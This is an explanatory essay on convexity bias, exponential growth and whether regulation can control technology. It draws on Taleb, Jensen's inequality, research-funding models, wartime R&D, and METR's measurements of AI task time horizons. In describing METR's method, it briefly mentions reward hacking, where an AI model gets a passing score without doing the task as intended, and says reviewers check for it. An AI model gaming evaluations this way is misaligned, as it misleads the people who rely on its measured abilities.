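# Convexity bias and the claim that technology cannot be controlled by regulation or organisation

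## The claim and the terms it uses

Convexity bias is the name that Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, gave in 2012 to the gain from trial and error when failures do little harm and successes bring large benefits. A related but much broader claim is that nobody can control what technology emerges, whether by regulation or by planning. People who make this claim reason that technology grows along an upward-bending curve, while laws and organisations change far more slowly.

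Kusnezov and Jones (2017), two scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency, give a formal version of the claim in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?* They contrast nuclear weapons, which cost so much that only a few states ever had to reach agreement, with hacking tools and gene editing, which are cheap and available almost everywhere. In their model, many players repeatedly choose among many strategies and learn from the results. The players settle into stable behaviour only if α/β is at least about √p, where p is the number of players, α (between 0 and 1) is the rate at which they forget past results, and β is how strongly they favour whatever has worked before. With 100 players, β could be no more than about a tenth of α, so players would have to choose almost at random. Kusnezov and Jones judge that hackers remember well and repeat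 what works, so their behaviour falls far short of the condition for stability. They conclude that it may be impossible to regulate such technologies "in the traditional sense".

The result is weaker than that conclusion. Kusnezov and Jones choose the values for hackers by judgement rather than measurement. They also say the unstable region has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no single player gains by leaving), but John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may randomise. The model instead shows that players who learn in this way fail to reach an equilibrium. A law that halved the number of attackers would still achieve something, even if the behaviour of the remaining ones never became stable.

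The formula does not include the speed of technological change. Buchanan (2017) retold the paper for newspaper readers in *How technology might get out of control*, under the line that the pace of change "may make regulation by humans impossible". This turned an argument about the number of players into one about speed. Such shifts are easy to make because the broader claim combines several largely unrelated arguments.

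### Pace, planning and inevitability

The pace argument is that technology compounds, with each gain enlarging the base for the next, while parliaments and regulators revise their rules at a roughly steady rate. Legal scholars call the resulting lag the pacing problem. Azhar, in *Exponential Gap*, a talk based on his book *Exponential*, attributes it to humans having evolved for a linear world. But a lag alone does not amount to a loss of control. Speed limits came after cars and still slow them down. To conclude that technology cannot be controlled, one must also show that delay destroys the chance to act. There is a serious reason to think it sometimes does. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

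The planning argument holds that if progress comes from scattered trial and error, no ministry or head office can know in advance which trial will succeed, and so none can steer progress. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this to lawmaking with a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay on dispersed knowledge: legislators lack "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and without it they cannot make fine-grained decisions that maximise welfare. Even if that is right, it does not follow that a government unable to pick the winning trial is also unable to forbid the trials, tax them or slow them down. Choosing the best design for a reactor takes knowledge that officials may not have, but refusing a building licence takes very little, and the refusal is binding even if it is foolish.

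Then there is inevitability. Whatever pays, someone will build, and if one firm or country holds back, a rival will go ahead. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen serves as an example: he rejects technological determinism in theory, yet his optimism rests on a "market-driven inevitability". (Technological determinism in its strong form, on the definition in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change.)

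Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, a related but more careful argument. It holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Eventually" can mean a very long time. One of Sandberg's illustrations is Charles Babbage's programmable calculating machine, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and which mostly existed by 1991. If such a long wait is consistent with the conjecture, the conjecture does not show that a government is powerless over the next ten years. To show that, one would have to establish that rivals will build much the same thing at much the same time whatever any one of them decides.

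Whether bans succeed seems to depend on the technology. Sandberg concludes from a survey of past bans that they tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to have it are strong, and when many parties are involved. They can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Still, he expects that somebody will sooner or later develop "lightweight" deadly technologies regardless of attempts to ban them.

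Belief in inevitability can also help to produce the race that seems to confirm it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, studied debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) and observed that people who expect AI to inevitably transform society create competitive pressure to get there first. A race between companies is therefore weaker evidence of inevitability, since some of them may be racing because everyone expects a race. The belief reaches lawmakers too. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that their stories about AI cast some forms of governance as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

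The pace argument can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a technology's output doubles every year and a legislature needs five years to pass a law, so that output is 32 times larger by the time the law arrives. If three state-funded laboratories do all the work to a published plan, and nobody else can afford the equipment, the law still lags, but the work is planned and the treasury could end it by withholding next year's money. A technology can also be inevitable without developing quickly. Leonardo da Vinci imagined a machine that would fly by airscrew, and helicopters arrived centuries later.

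Azhar accepts the pace argument but rejects the conclusion. He thinks the gap between technology and institutions "is not inevitable", and he told the investment firm Baillie Gifford in an interview (2021), "Technology, it turns out, is something that we control". An essay in the magazine Quillette (2026) comes nearer to the full claim. Its author writes that innovation is relentless, "often outpacing regulation", that technology inevitably spreads, and that it cannot be recalled after its release. But the author presents these as recurring patterns and denies that they are deterministic laws.

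### Curves that bend upward

A curve is convex if it bends upward, so that equal steps along the horizontal axis bring ever larger gains. Exponential growth is one example. A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its current size, so it always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then flattens toward a limit.

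The table starts four quantities at 1 and follows them for ten years.

| Year | Straight line (adds 1 a year) | Convex but not exponential (1 + year²) | Exponential (doubles every year) | S-curve (limit of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 37 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 65 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 1,024 | 91 |

In year 4 the three curved columns stand at 17, 16 and 14, which would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements. By year 10 the exponential is more than ten times as high as either of the others. The S-curve in the table bends upward only until it reaches half its limit, between years 6 and 7, and after that each year adds less than the one before. We therefore cannot tell from a steep early climb whether it will last, unless we have a separate reason to think the limit is far off.

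### Jensen's inequality and the uses of "convexity bias"

Convex curves have a property that matters as soon as anyone is uncertain about the future. The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved it in 1906. If f is a convex function and X is an uncertain quantity, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E stands for the average over the possible values. In words, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. Taleb (2011), in *Antifragility*, illustrates it with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25. If one squares each of the six possible rolls and then takes the average, the answer is about 15.17. Mathematicians call the difference, here about 2.9, the Jensen gap.

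The same thing happens with growth rates. Suppose a quantity will grow for ten years at either 10% or 50% a year, with equal odds. At the average rate of 30%, it would end up 13.8 times its starting size. But it would end up 2.6 times as large at 10% and 57.7 times as large at 50%, and the average of those outcomes is 30.1. The Jensen gap is 16.3, which is larger than the estimate made from the average rate. Over five years the gap is only 0.9, and over one year it is zero because one year's growth is a straight-line function of the rate. The gap also shrinks when the rate is less uncertain, falling to 3.8 over ten years if the possible rates are 20% and 40%.

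None of this makes the quantity grow faster, and it does not grow 30-fold in either future. The fast case raises the average, but half the time the result is far below even the modest estimate. The practical risk is to people who plan around a single middle number. A regulator who assumed 30% a year would prepare for 14-fold growth and have an even chance of facing growth four times as large.

Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, defines the convexity bias as the difference between trial and error in which gains and harms are equal and trial and error with a convex payoff. A note to the essay gives the simplest such payoff, max(x, 0), in which a researcher keeps the result x of a trial if it is good and loses nothing if it is bad. The convexity bias is the Jensen gap of that payoff, so it is a special case of the Jensen gap. In *Mathematical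 Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), Taleb and Raphael Douady extended the term to any function with an uncertain rate, which would include the growth example above, but "Jensen gap" already names the general quantity. Bond traders use "convexity bias" for the small difference between the interest rate implied by a futures contract and the rate on the matching forward contract. Some people also use it loosely for the tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows. That error of judgement is called exponential growth bias, and a person without it could still profit from trial and error with a convex payoff.

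Taleb's 2012 essay supports the broader claim less than its vocabulary suggests. The essay is about how to fund research, and it recommends, for instance, spreading money over as many small trials as possible. Taleb objects to people who credit discovery to luck because luck cannot guide anyone, whereas the convexity bias "can lead to a formal policy of decision making under uncertainty". He does write that strategic planning has never borne fruit and that "top-down centralized decisions tend to fail". A defender of the planning argument can fairly quote both remarks, but they concern the way a rigid plan throws away options. Taleb does not argue anywhere in the essay that regulation of technology fails.

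### What "controlled" can mean

The word "controlled" is as ambiguous as "convexity". Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Sandberg lists this among the less successful attempts to rein in a technology, which is reasonable, since margarine is now legal there. But the ban also kept a cheap and popular product off the legal market for decades. Whether Canada "controlled" margarine depends on which effect is meant.

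A governance measure can stop a technology, delay it, redirect it or attach conditions to it, and Sandberg's survey includes an example of each. Lasers designed to blind people were stopped when states agreed on a protocol against them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. The margarine case is an example of delay. Research that destroys human embryos was redirected after Congress barred federal money for it in 1996, and it continued with money from private sources and individual US states. Recording devices had conditions attached. American music and film companies failed to get the devices outlawed, but some of the bills they backed led to taxes on recording media, with the proceeds going to the companies.

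Without these distinctions, the claim that technology cannot be controlled is too easy to defend and too easy to attack. If control means stopping a technology everywhere and for good, almost nothing counts as control. Sandberg finds that none of the bans was watertight, and even the laser protocol left room for weapons that dazzle people without blinding them. Almost every law counts, however, if control means attaching any condition at all. Someone can use file sharing or recreational drugs to show that control fails in the strict sense, then apply that conclusion to a proposal for only a delay or a safety test.

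Regulation can also have an effect without being beneficial. Margarine's long absence from Canadian shops shows that a government can delay a technology for decades, but not that the delay much benefited anyone other than dairy farmers.

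## Taleb's model of trial and error in research

Taleb's 2012 essay argues that luck cannot explain a long run of gains in medicine and engineering, even though much of both seems to have come from accidents, because pure chance brings as many setbacks as advances. Trial and error alone cannot explain it either, since errors also make planes crash and buildings collapse. Taleb argues that the payoff must be convex, and gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the new recipe only if it is better. The cook needs no chemical theory of flavour. She has an option in the financial sense, meaning the right to keep a result without any obligation to do so.

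### What the option is worth

In Taleb's model, the payoff from a trial with result x is max(x, 0), because the researcher can discard failures. Suppose x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, which measures how widely results spread. A researcher who must accept every result gains nothing on average. A researcher who can discard failures gets zero in half of the trials and about 0.80s on average in the other half, or about 0.40s per trial (exactly s/√(2π)). The payoff at the average result is zero, so this entire gain is convexity bias, and it doubles if s doubles.

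A researcher who has knowledge instead raises her average result to 0.2s, but she must accept every result, good or bad, so she earns half as much per trial as the ignorant tinkerer. After 1,000 trials the tinkerer has about 400s and the knowledgeable researcher about 200s, while someone who relies on pure chance is near zero, give or take about 32s. Taleb compared the same three approaches in a computer simulation, and the tinkerer came out far ahead of the knowledgeable researcher. In *Trial With Small Error*, a talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) described the contest as one between a very intelligent person who knows where he is going but has no convexity in his payoff, and a person who has no idea where he is going but has convexity.

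Tinkering outperforms knowledge only when the advantage from knowledge is below 0.40s. If knowledge adds one unit to every result, tinkering needs a spread (s) of more than 2.5 units to do better. Taleb allows for this, since he claims that tinkering is better only "under some level of uncertainty" and exempts physics from his account of how discoveries happen.

The ranking also depends on the knowledgeable researcher being unable to discard bad results. If she can, she earns about 0.51s per trial, more than either researcher did before. Most real laboratories have some knowledge and some freedom to abandon a bad result. Taleb's own example of convex trials is Gerhard Domagk, who tested hundreds of dyes in the search for the first antimicrobial drugs without much understanding of the biology. But chemists already knew that some dyes stain bacteria and not the surrounding tissue, which was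 a reason to start with dyes.

Critics have told Taleb that his proposal amounts to buying lottery tickets. He replies that people notoriously overpay for lottery tickets and that a lottery has a known top prize, whereas nobody knows the upper limit of what research can bring. The lack of a known limit is a good reason to expect large wins, but it does not settle whether a trial is worth its cost. In the simple model, a trial is worth making only if it costs less than 0.40s.

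### Seven rules for funding research

Taleb draws seven rules from the model. The first, which follows from that point about price, is that improving the payoff is easier than learning what one is looking for. The way to improve it is to make each trial cheaper.

The second rule is to divide the budget equally among N projects and make N as large as possible. Taleb argues that one trial in a thousand may bring half of all the gains, and nobody knows in advance which one. If each project has one chance in 1,000 of being such a winner, a funder who backs 10 projects has a 1% chance of holding at least one, and a funder who backs 500 has a 39% chance. Taleb called the equal split "optimal" in a draft of the essay, then softened this to "almost always best" in the published version. Even the softer claim needs a condition, because spreading the money raises the average payoff only when a small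 project has nearly the same chance of discovery as a large one. If a project's payoff shrinks in proportion to its funding, spreading makes the result steadier but does not change the average. The condition is plausible for testing dyes but false for a moon rocket, because an unfinished rocket cannot fly.

The third rule is to keep plans short and leave frequent exits. Taleb writes that five one-year options in a row are "vastly more valuable" than a single five-year option. In the model, a funder who can keep each good year and discard each bad one earns 5 × 0.40s, or about 2.0s. A funder who commits for five years and then accepts or rejects the total earns about 0.89s, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The yearly options are therefore worth a little over twice as much. This assumes that each year produces something worth keeping, which is not true of a project like a factory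 that is useful only when finished.

Taleb advises funders to back people rather than plans, because capable people change course when an opening appears and typically try six or seven ventures before one works. He also warns against unnecessary complexity. His example is that people had the wheel for at least five millennia before anyone put wheels on a suitcase. He holds that theory grows out of practice more often than the reverse, and that, outside fields such as physics, hobbyists contributed far more to the industrial revolution than fundamental research did.

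The last rule is to pay for negative results. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds works. A team that tests them at random will need about 500 tests on average to find it, while a team that already knows 500 of the failures will need about 250. But a company that has paid for its failures has reason to hide them from its rivals, so somebody has to buy the results or make companies publish them.

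The rules therefore amount to a way of organising research. Even if the planning argument is right that no ministry or head office can know which trial will succeed, a ministry could still split its grants widely, review them every year and pay for a catalogue of failures. Officials would have to accept, though, that most of the money will go to projects that fail, which is politically awkward.

Greg Satell, a writer on innovation, thinks Taleb is hostile to new technology. His article *What Nassim Taleb Misses About Technology and Innovation* (Digital Tonto, 2013) responds to passages in Taleb's book *Antifragile* that mock technology conferences for their love of novelty. Satell argues that technologists know most of their efforts will fail and pursue rare large successes anyway. He adds that modern computing grew out of an obscure crisis in mathematical logic, whose main figures never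 imagined practical uses. Satell says Taleb accused him of mischaracterising his views but declined to point out specific mistakes. Satell later wrote in the comments that Taleb had sent him the 2012 essay in reply.

The essay fairly answers most of the complaint, since Satell's technologists, who fail often and occasionally have a big success, are doing what it recommends. Satell mostly objects to Taleb's taste. The logic example is a bigger problem for Taleb, because the theory came decades before the machines. It counts against the fifth rule, but hardly against the option to discard, since nobody had directed the logicians towards computers.

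### When failure costs more than success pays

Taleb's payoff sets the cost of a failure at zero. A small change lets failures cost something. The change is not Taleb's, and the figures that follow from it are plain arithmetic rather than the findings of any study. Let a success still pay x, but let a failure cost k times its size. The average result per trial becomes

0.40s − k × 0.40s = 0.40s(1 − k),

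which is positive when k is below 1 and negative when k is above 1.

| k | What a failure costs | Average result per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (Taleb's payoff) | +0.40s |
| 0.5 | Half its size | +0.20s |
| 1 | Its full size (pure chance) | 0 |
| 3 | Three times its size | −0.80s |

At k = 0.5 the tinkerer only matches the researcher whose knowledge was worth 0.2s. When k is above 1, the payoff curve bends downward, so a wider spread of results makes the average loss larger. Taleb calls anything that uncertainty harms in this way fragile.

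The value of k can differ between the people who run a trial and the people who live with its results. Suppose k is 3 for society as a whole, and a company collects all the gains but bears only a tenth of the harm. The company's own k is then 0.3, so it earns 0.28s on the average trial while society loses 0.80s. The company therefore has good reason to run as many trials as it can, and to prefer the most variable ones, even if no one there is foolish or malicious.

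A rule can close this gap without forbidding the trials. Suppose a regulator requires containment or a staged release, so that society can lose no more than 0.75s on any trial, and the gains from success are unaffected. Society's average goes from −0.80s to +0.06s. Real rules also reduce the gains from success, and if this one destroyed more than about 15% of them, society would be losing again. The case for capping losses therefore depends on how precisely the cap can separate failures from successes. Taleb also requires losses to be small. In the Stanford talk he called "trial and error" a misnomer and said that the error "has to be small". Errors in a kitchen are naturally small, but a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses has to take measures to keep them small.

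Averages are of little use when a single loss can prevent any further trials. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such a loss ruin and point out that small risks of it accumulate. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after 50,000. When an action might cause systemic and irreversible harm, they want its proposers to show that it is almost certainly safe before going ahead. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local risks, among which they include small-scale nuclear energy because its dangers are limited and well studied. They apply the stricter standard to genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed irreversibly, and ask for "severe limits" on them.

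Taleb, who named the convexity bias, also favours restricting a technology. He and his co-authors see no conflict, because they think progress has come from tinkering "where mistakes are bounded". They are still wary of regulators who add new interventions on top of old risks, and prefer barriers that keep a failure local, or removing the dangerous activity altogether.

The weak point in Taleb and colleagues' argument is how they decide which risks are ruinous. Once a harm counts as infinite, any probability above zero outweighs any benefit, so the dispute becomes whether the harm is systemic. The calculation about 10,000 exposures also assumes that each exposure carries a real risk. If engineered crops carry none, no number of harvests adds up to ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat past safety as weak evidence, like surviving a round of Russian roulette, and say that only a very long record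 would count. Readers who share their view of engineered crops will find this compelling, but the argument does not by itself show that the crops carry a risk of ruin.

### A fee, freedom and a hard limit

Regulators usually know less than developers and learn more slowly. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, examines what a regulator can do about this. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and neither side knows which at the start. The developer learns privately as the work advances, and the work is irreversible, just as people who have learned to build a bomb do not forget how. At any given level of optimism, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does. One of several possible reasons the paper gives is that the developer bears only part of the harm, which is the difference in k from the example above. Liability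 after the fact narrows the gap but cannot close it, because a company can lose no more than it has.

The regulator chooses a schedule of taxes on development. The schedule that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn, charges a fixed fee at the start, adds no further tax on research up to a limit, and stops research completely at that limit.

The free stretch in the middle lets the developer react to bad news. A developer who becomes pessimistic enough will quit, and the regulator, who is always more cautious, would want to quit then too. The hard limit protects against the opposite case, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology's only harm is a rare catastrophe. Each month without one makes the developer a little more confident, enough to carry on, though a regulator with the same information would stop. Without a limit, the regulator's expected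 losses can grow without bound, even when both sides dislike risk. A tax that rises in a straight line with development does not prevent this, but one whose rate rises steeply enough does.

The scheme looks like a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets firms test new products under supervision without immediately meeting all the usual rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that by 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology. The resemblance is loose, because the scheme's safety in the model comes from a hard limit on development, which a sandbox that only relaxes the rules lacks. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the limit can change as the regulator learns, provided it depends on the regulator's own beliefs and not on the developer's private confidence. This gives regulators a reason to pay for their own expertise.

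This works only if the regulator can see how far development has gone and can enforce the stop. Those are roughly the conditions under which Sandberg found that bans can work. A limit on a technology that anyone can develop cheaply in a garage would fail for the reasons he gives. Where the conditions hold, the model shows that a regulator can protect the public without predicting the technology. The measure first imposes conditions, then delays or stops development at the limit.

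### Wartime research, penicillin and Apollo

Taleb's remark that centralised decisions tend to fail is partly a claim about history, and the American government's wartime research effort is a hard case for it. In June 1940 a few leading American scientists took President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal to apply research to military problems. The resulting agency became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) a year later. Gross and Sampat report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022) that it grew to about 1,500 people and spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, mostly with firms and universities. Its work covered radar, rockets, early atomic research, vaccines and malaria drugs. According to ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023), a summary from a Washington think tank, the contracts led to 7,900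 inventions and over 3,100 patents.

OSRD set its priorities centrally, together with the army and navy, but left the work to contractors. According to the London School of Economics blog article *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), it managed risk by funding parallel efforts on its most uncertain and valuable problems. The malaria programme screened thousands of compounds, much as Domagk had worked through his dyes. Taleb could reasonably claim these as convex methods. But the decision to look for a malaria drug, rather than for whatever might turn up, was made centrally. Gross and Sampat write that the medical branch moved American research from peacetime problems towards the needs of the war, which is a clear case of government redirecting technology. The funding also did not follow the 1/N rule, since ten states received 90% of it.

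Each account explains part of the history of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect in 1928 because a mould had contaminated one of his dishes, and Taleb cites the drug among discoveries with abnormally large benefits. For more than a decade afterwards, however, there was almost no penicillin to give to patients. OSRD then supported mass production. The spread of possible results was narrower at this stage than it had been for Fleming, because everyone knew what they wanted and roughly that it could be done. The remaining difficulty was making enough penicillin, and the programme had to continue until it had done so.

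Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions funded by the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). They found that the spending spurred technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech entrepreneurship and employment, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is strong evidence that a government can shape where technology develops for a generation. It is weaker evidence on Taleb's question, because nobody can observe how much Americans would have invented if the same sum had gone to ten times as many small projects.

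The Apollo programme is a purer example of direction. President John F. Kennedy set the goal in 1961, NASA compared several routes to the Moon and picked one in 1962, and two astronauts landed in 1969. Apollo does not strictly contradict the essay, because Taleb exempts physics and the physics of the flight was well understood. In the arithmetic above, the value of knowledge was large compared with the remaining uncertainty. Failure could also do great harm. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967, and trial and error works poorly when k is that high. Apollo is still a counterexample for anyone who quotes Taleb to show that a head office can never steer a technology.

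A few famous successes do not prove that directed programmes usually work, because people remember the Moon landing and forget the cancelled projects. Taleb and colleagues mention an attempt to modernise American air traffic control by conventional engineering, which its sponsors abandoned after spending $3–6 billion without changing any part of the system. Gross and Sampat caution against generalising from the Office of Scientific Research and Development's work in the Second World War. The problems were urgent, much of the first-hand testimony comes from people with a stake in the agency's reputation, and its director, Vannevar Bush, said that it had depended on existing basic knowledge.

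The economist Amar Bhidé gives another reason why innovation is hard to command. In his book *The Venturesome Economy* (2008) he describes it as a game with many players, in which the inventors of basic technologies matter no more than the firms that turn them into products and the customers who take a chance on them. A government can order a laboratory to build something, but it is much harder to make millions of people find it useful. OSRD and NASA hardly faced this difficulty, because the army and navy had helped to choose OSRD's problems and were waiting for the results, and NASA flew its own rockets. Governments can therefore direct innovation most easily when they are also the customer. When they are not, they can still pay other people to become customers, as several governments did with solar power.

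## METR's time horizons and the forecasts drawn from them

A government that wants to direct or limit a technology needs some idea of how fast it will develop. For AI, the best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would grow from two hours to a working month in a little under four years.

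### How METR measures a horizon

METR tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. To measure how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Each model attempts every task six times, using software that gives it tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

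METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times in five, is a quarter of h if b is 1 and a sixteenth of h if b is 0.5.

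Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates, gives GPT-5 as an example, with a horizon of a little over two hours on the task suite used at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

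In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Five of them show the trend.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

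The recent values are slightly too high. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that restrains the shape of the curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This barely affects the long trend, because a 20% cut to the value for Opus 4.5 removes only about a third of a doubling from a series of six and a half doublings.

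The task suite was a bigger problem. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%, mostly because the tasks had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the rest.

The best models soon reached the top of this range. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) explains that the interval is so wide because METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it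 cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more, it warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with that suite.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR drew the human testers whose times set the scale from a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are contrived. METR concedes much of the objection about the tasks. Its testers start each task without background, as a new employee or freelancer would, so they probably take longer than an experienced colleague. The tasks also require no cooperation with other people. These faults affect the level of the curve more than its slope, provided that they are as large for the early models as for the recent ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) included self-driving and computer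 use, and found similar exponential trends there at very different absolute time horizons.

METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR found that growth was still exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, but models did worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the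 bar". The exponential trend is therefore well supported for checkable tasks, but nobody yet has a comparable trend for the others.

### The average forecast and the middle forecast

METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on the year the data starts. Suppose, for illustration, that each is equally likely to describe the future.

| Data used | Doubling time (days) | Growth after one year | Growth after two years | Days to a hundredfold rise |
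|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6× | 13× | 1,306 |
| From 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9× | 48× | 869 |
| From 2024 | 88.6 | 17.4× | 302× | 589 |
| Average of the three paths | – | 9.3× | 121× | about 700 |

After one year the average is a third higher than the middle path. After two years it is two and a half times as high, and the fast path accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. Growth at the average rate of 2.9 doublings a year would be 7.6-fold after one year and 57-fold after two. The Jensen gap, the amount by which the average exceeds these figures, therefore grows from 1.7 to about 64.

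The average path rises a hundredfold after about 700 days, but none of the three possible futures does so at that point. The fast one reaches that level nearly four months earlier, and the middle one more than five months later.

The average is the right number for someone whose costs rise in proportion to the horizon, which is roughly METR's position. If METR has to pay people to time tasks as long as the best model's horizon, its expected wage bill per task after two years is 121 times today's, and a budget for 48 times would on average be much too small. The middle path suits someone who needs a date as likely to be too early as too late, for example to settle a bet or schedule a review.

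Neither number is the right target for a safeguard that has to be ready in time. If each day late does nine times as much damage as each day early, the best target is the date with a one-in-ten chance that the threshold comes sooner. In the illustration, this means preparing for the fast path, which takes 589 days, even though that path is probably wrong.

A legislature could write a rule that takes effect when an AI model reaches a measured level of ability rather than on a set date, much like the hard limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. The rule would need a measure that still works at that level. METR released its enlarged suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated".

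### A curve in hours and a line in points

The same progress can look convex or straight, depending on the unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) shows a score of 167 points for that model, against 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, or a gain of about 16 points a year. An Epoch data insight from the same month puts the gain at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Adding a similar number of points each year produces a roughly straight line.

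The two measures are consistent with each other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The average and middle forecasts are nearly equal when measured in ECI points. If the rule of thumb holds for the 50% horizon too, the three paths in the table become gains of 9.3, 14.0 and 20.6 points a year. After two years the average gain is 29.2 points and the middle gain is 27.9. Converted back to hours, the middle gain is still 48-fold growth, but the average gain is 57-fold instead of 121-fold. Changing the unit can change the average forecast, but any unit that keeps the paths in the same order gives the same middle forecast and the same date for each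 path to cross a given level of ability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing unit can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially", because that requires a unit like the degree Celsius, which always marks the same increase in temperature, and no measure of AI ability has one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a statistical reason to doubt that equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty. He refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 may have come from models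 crossing that easy stretch.

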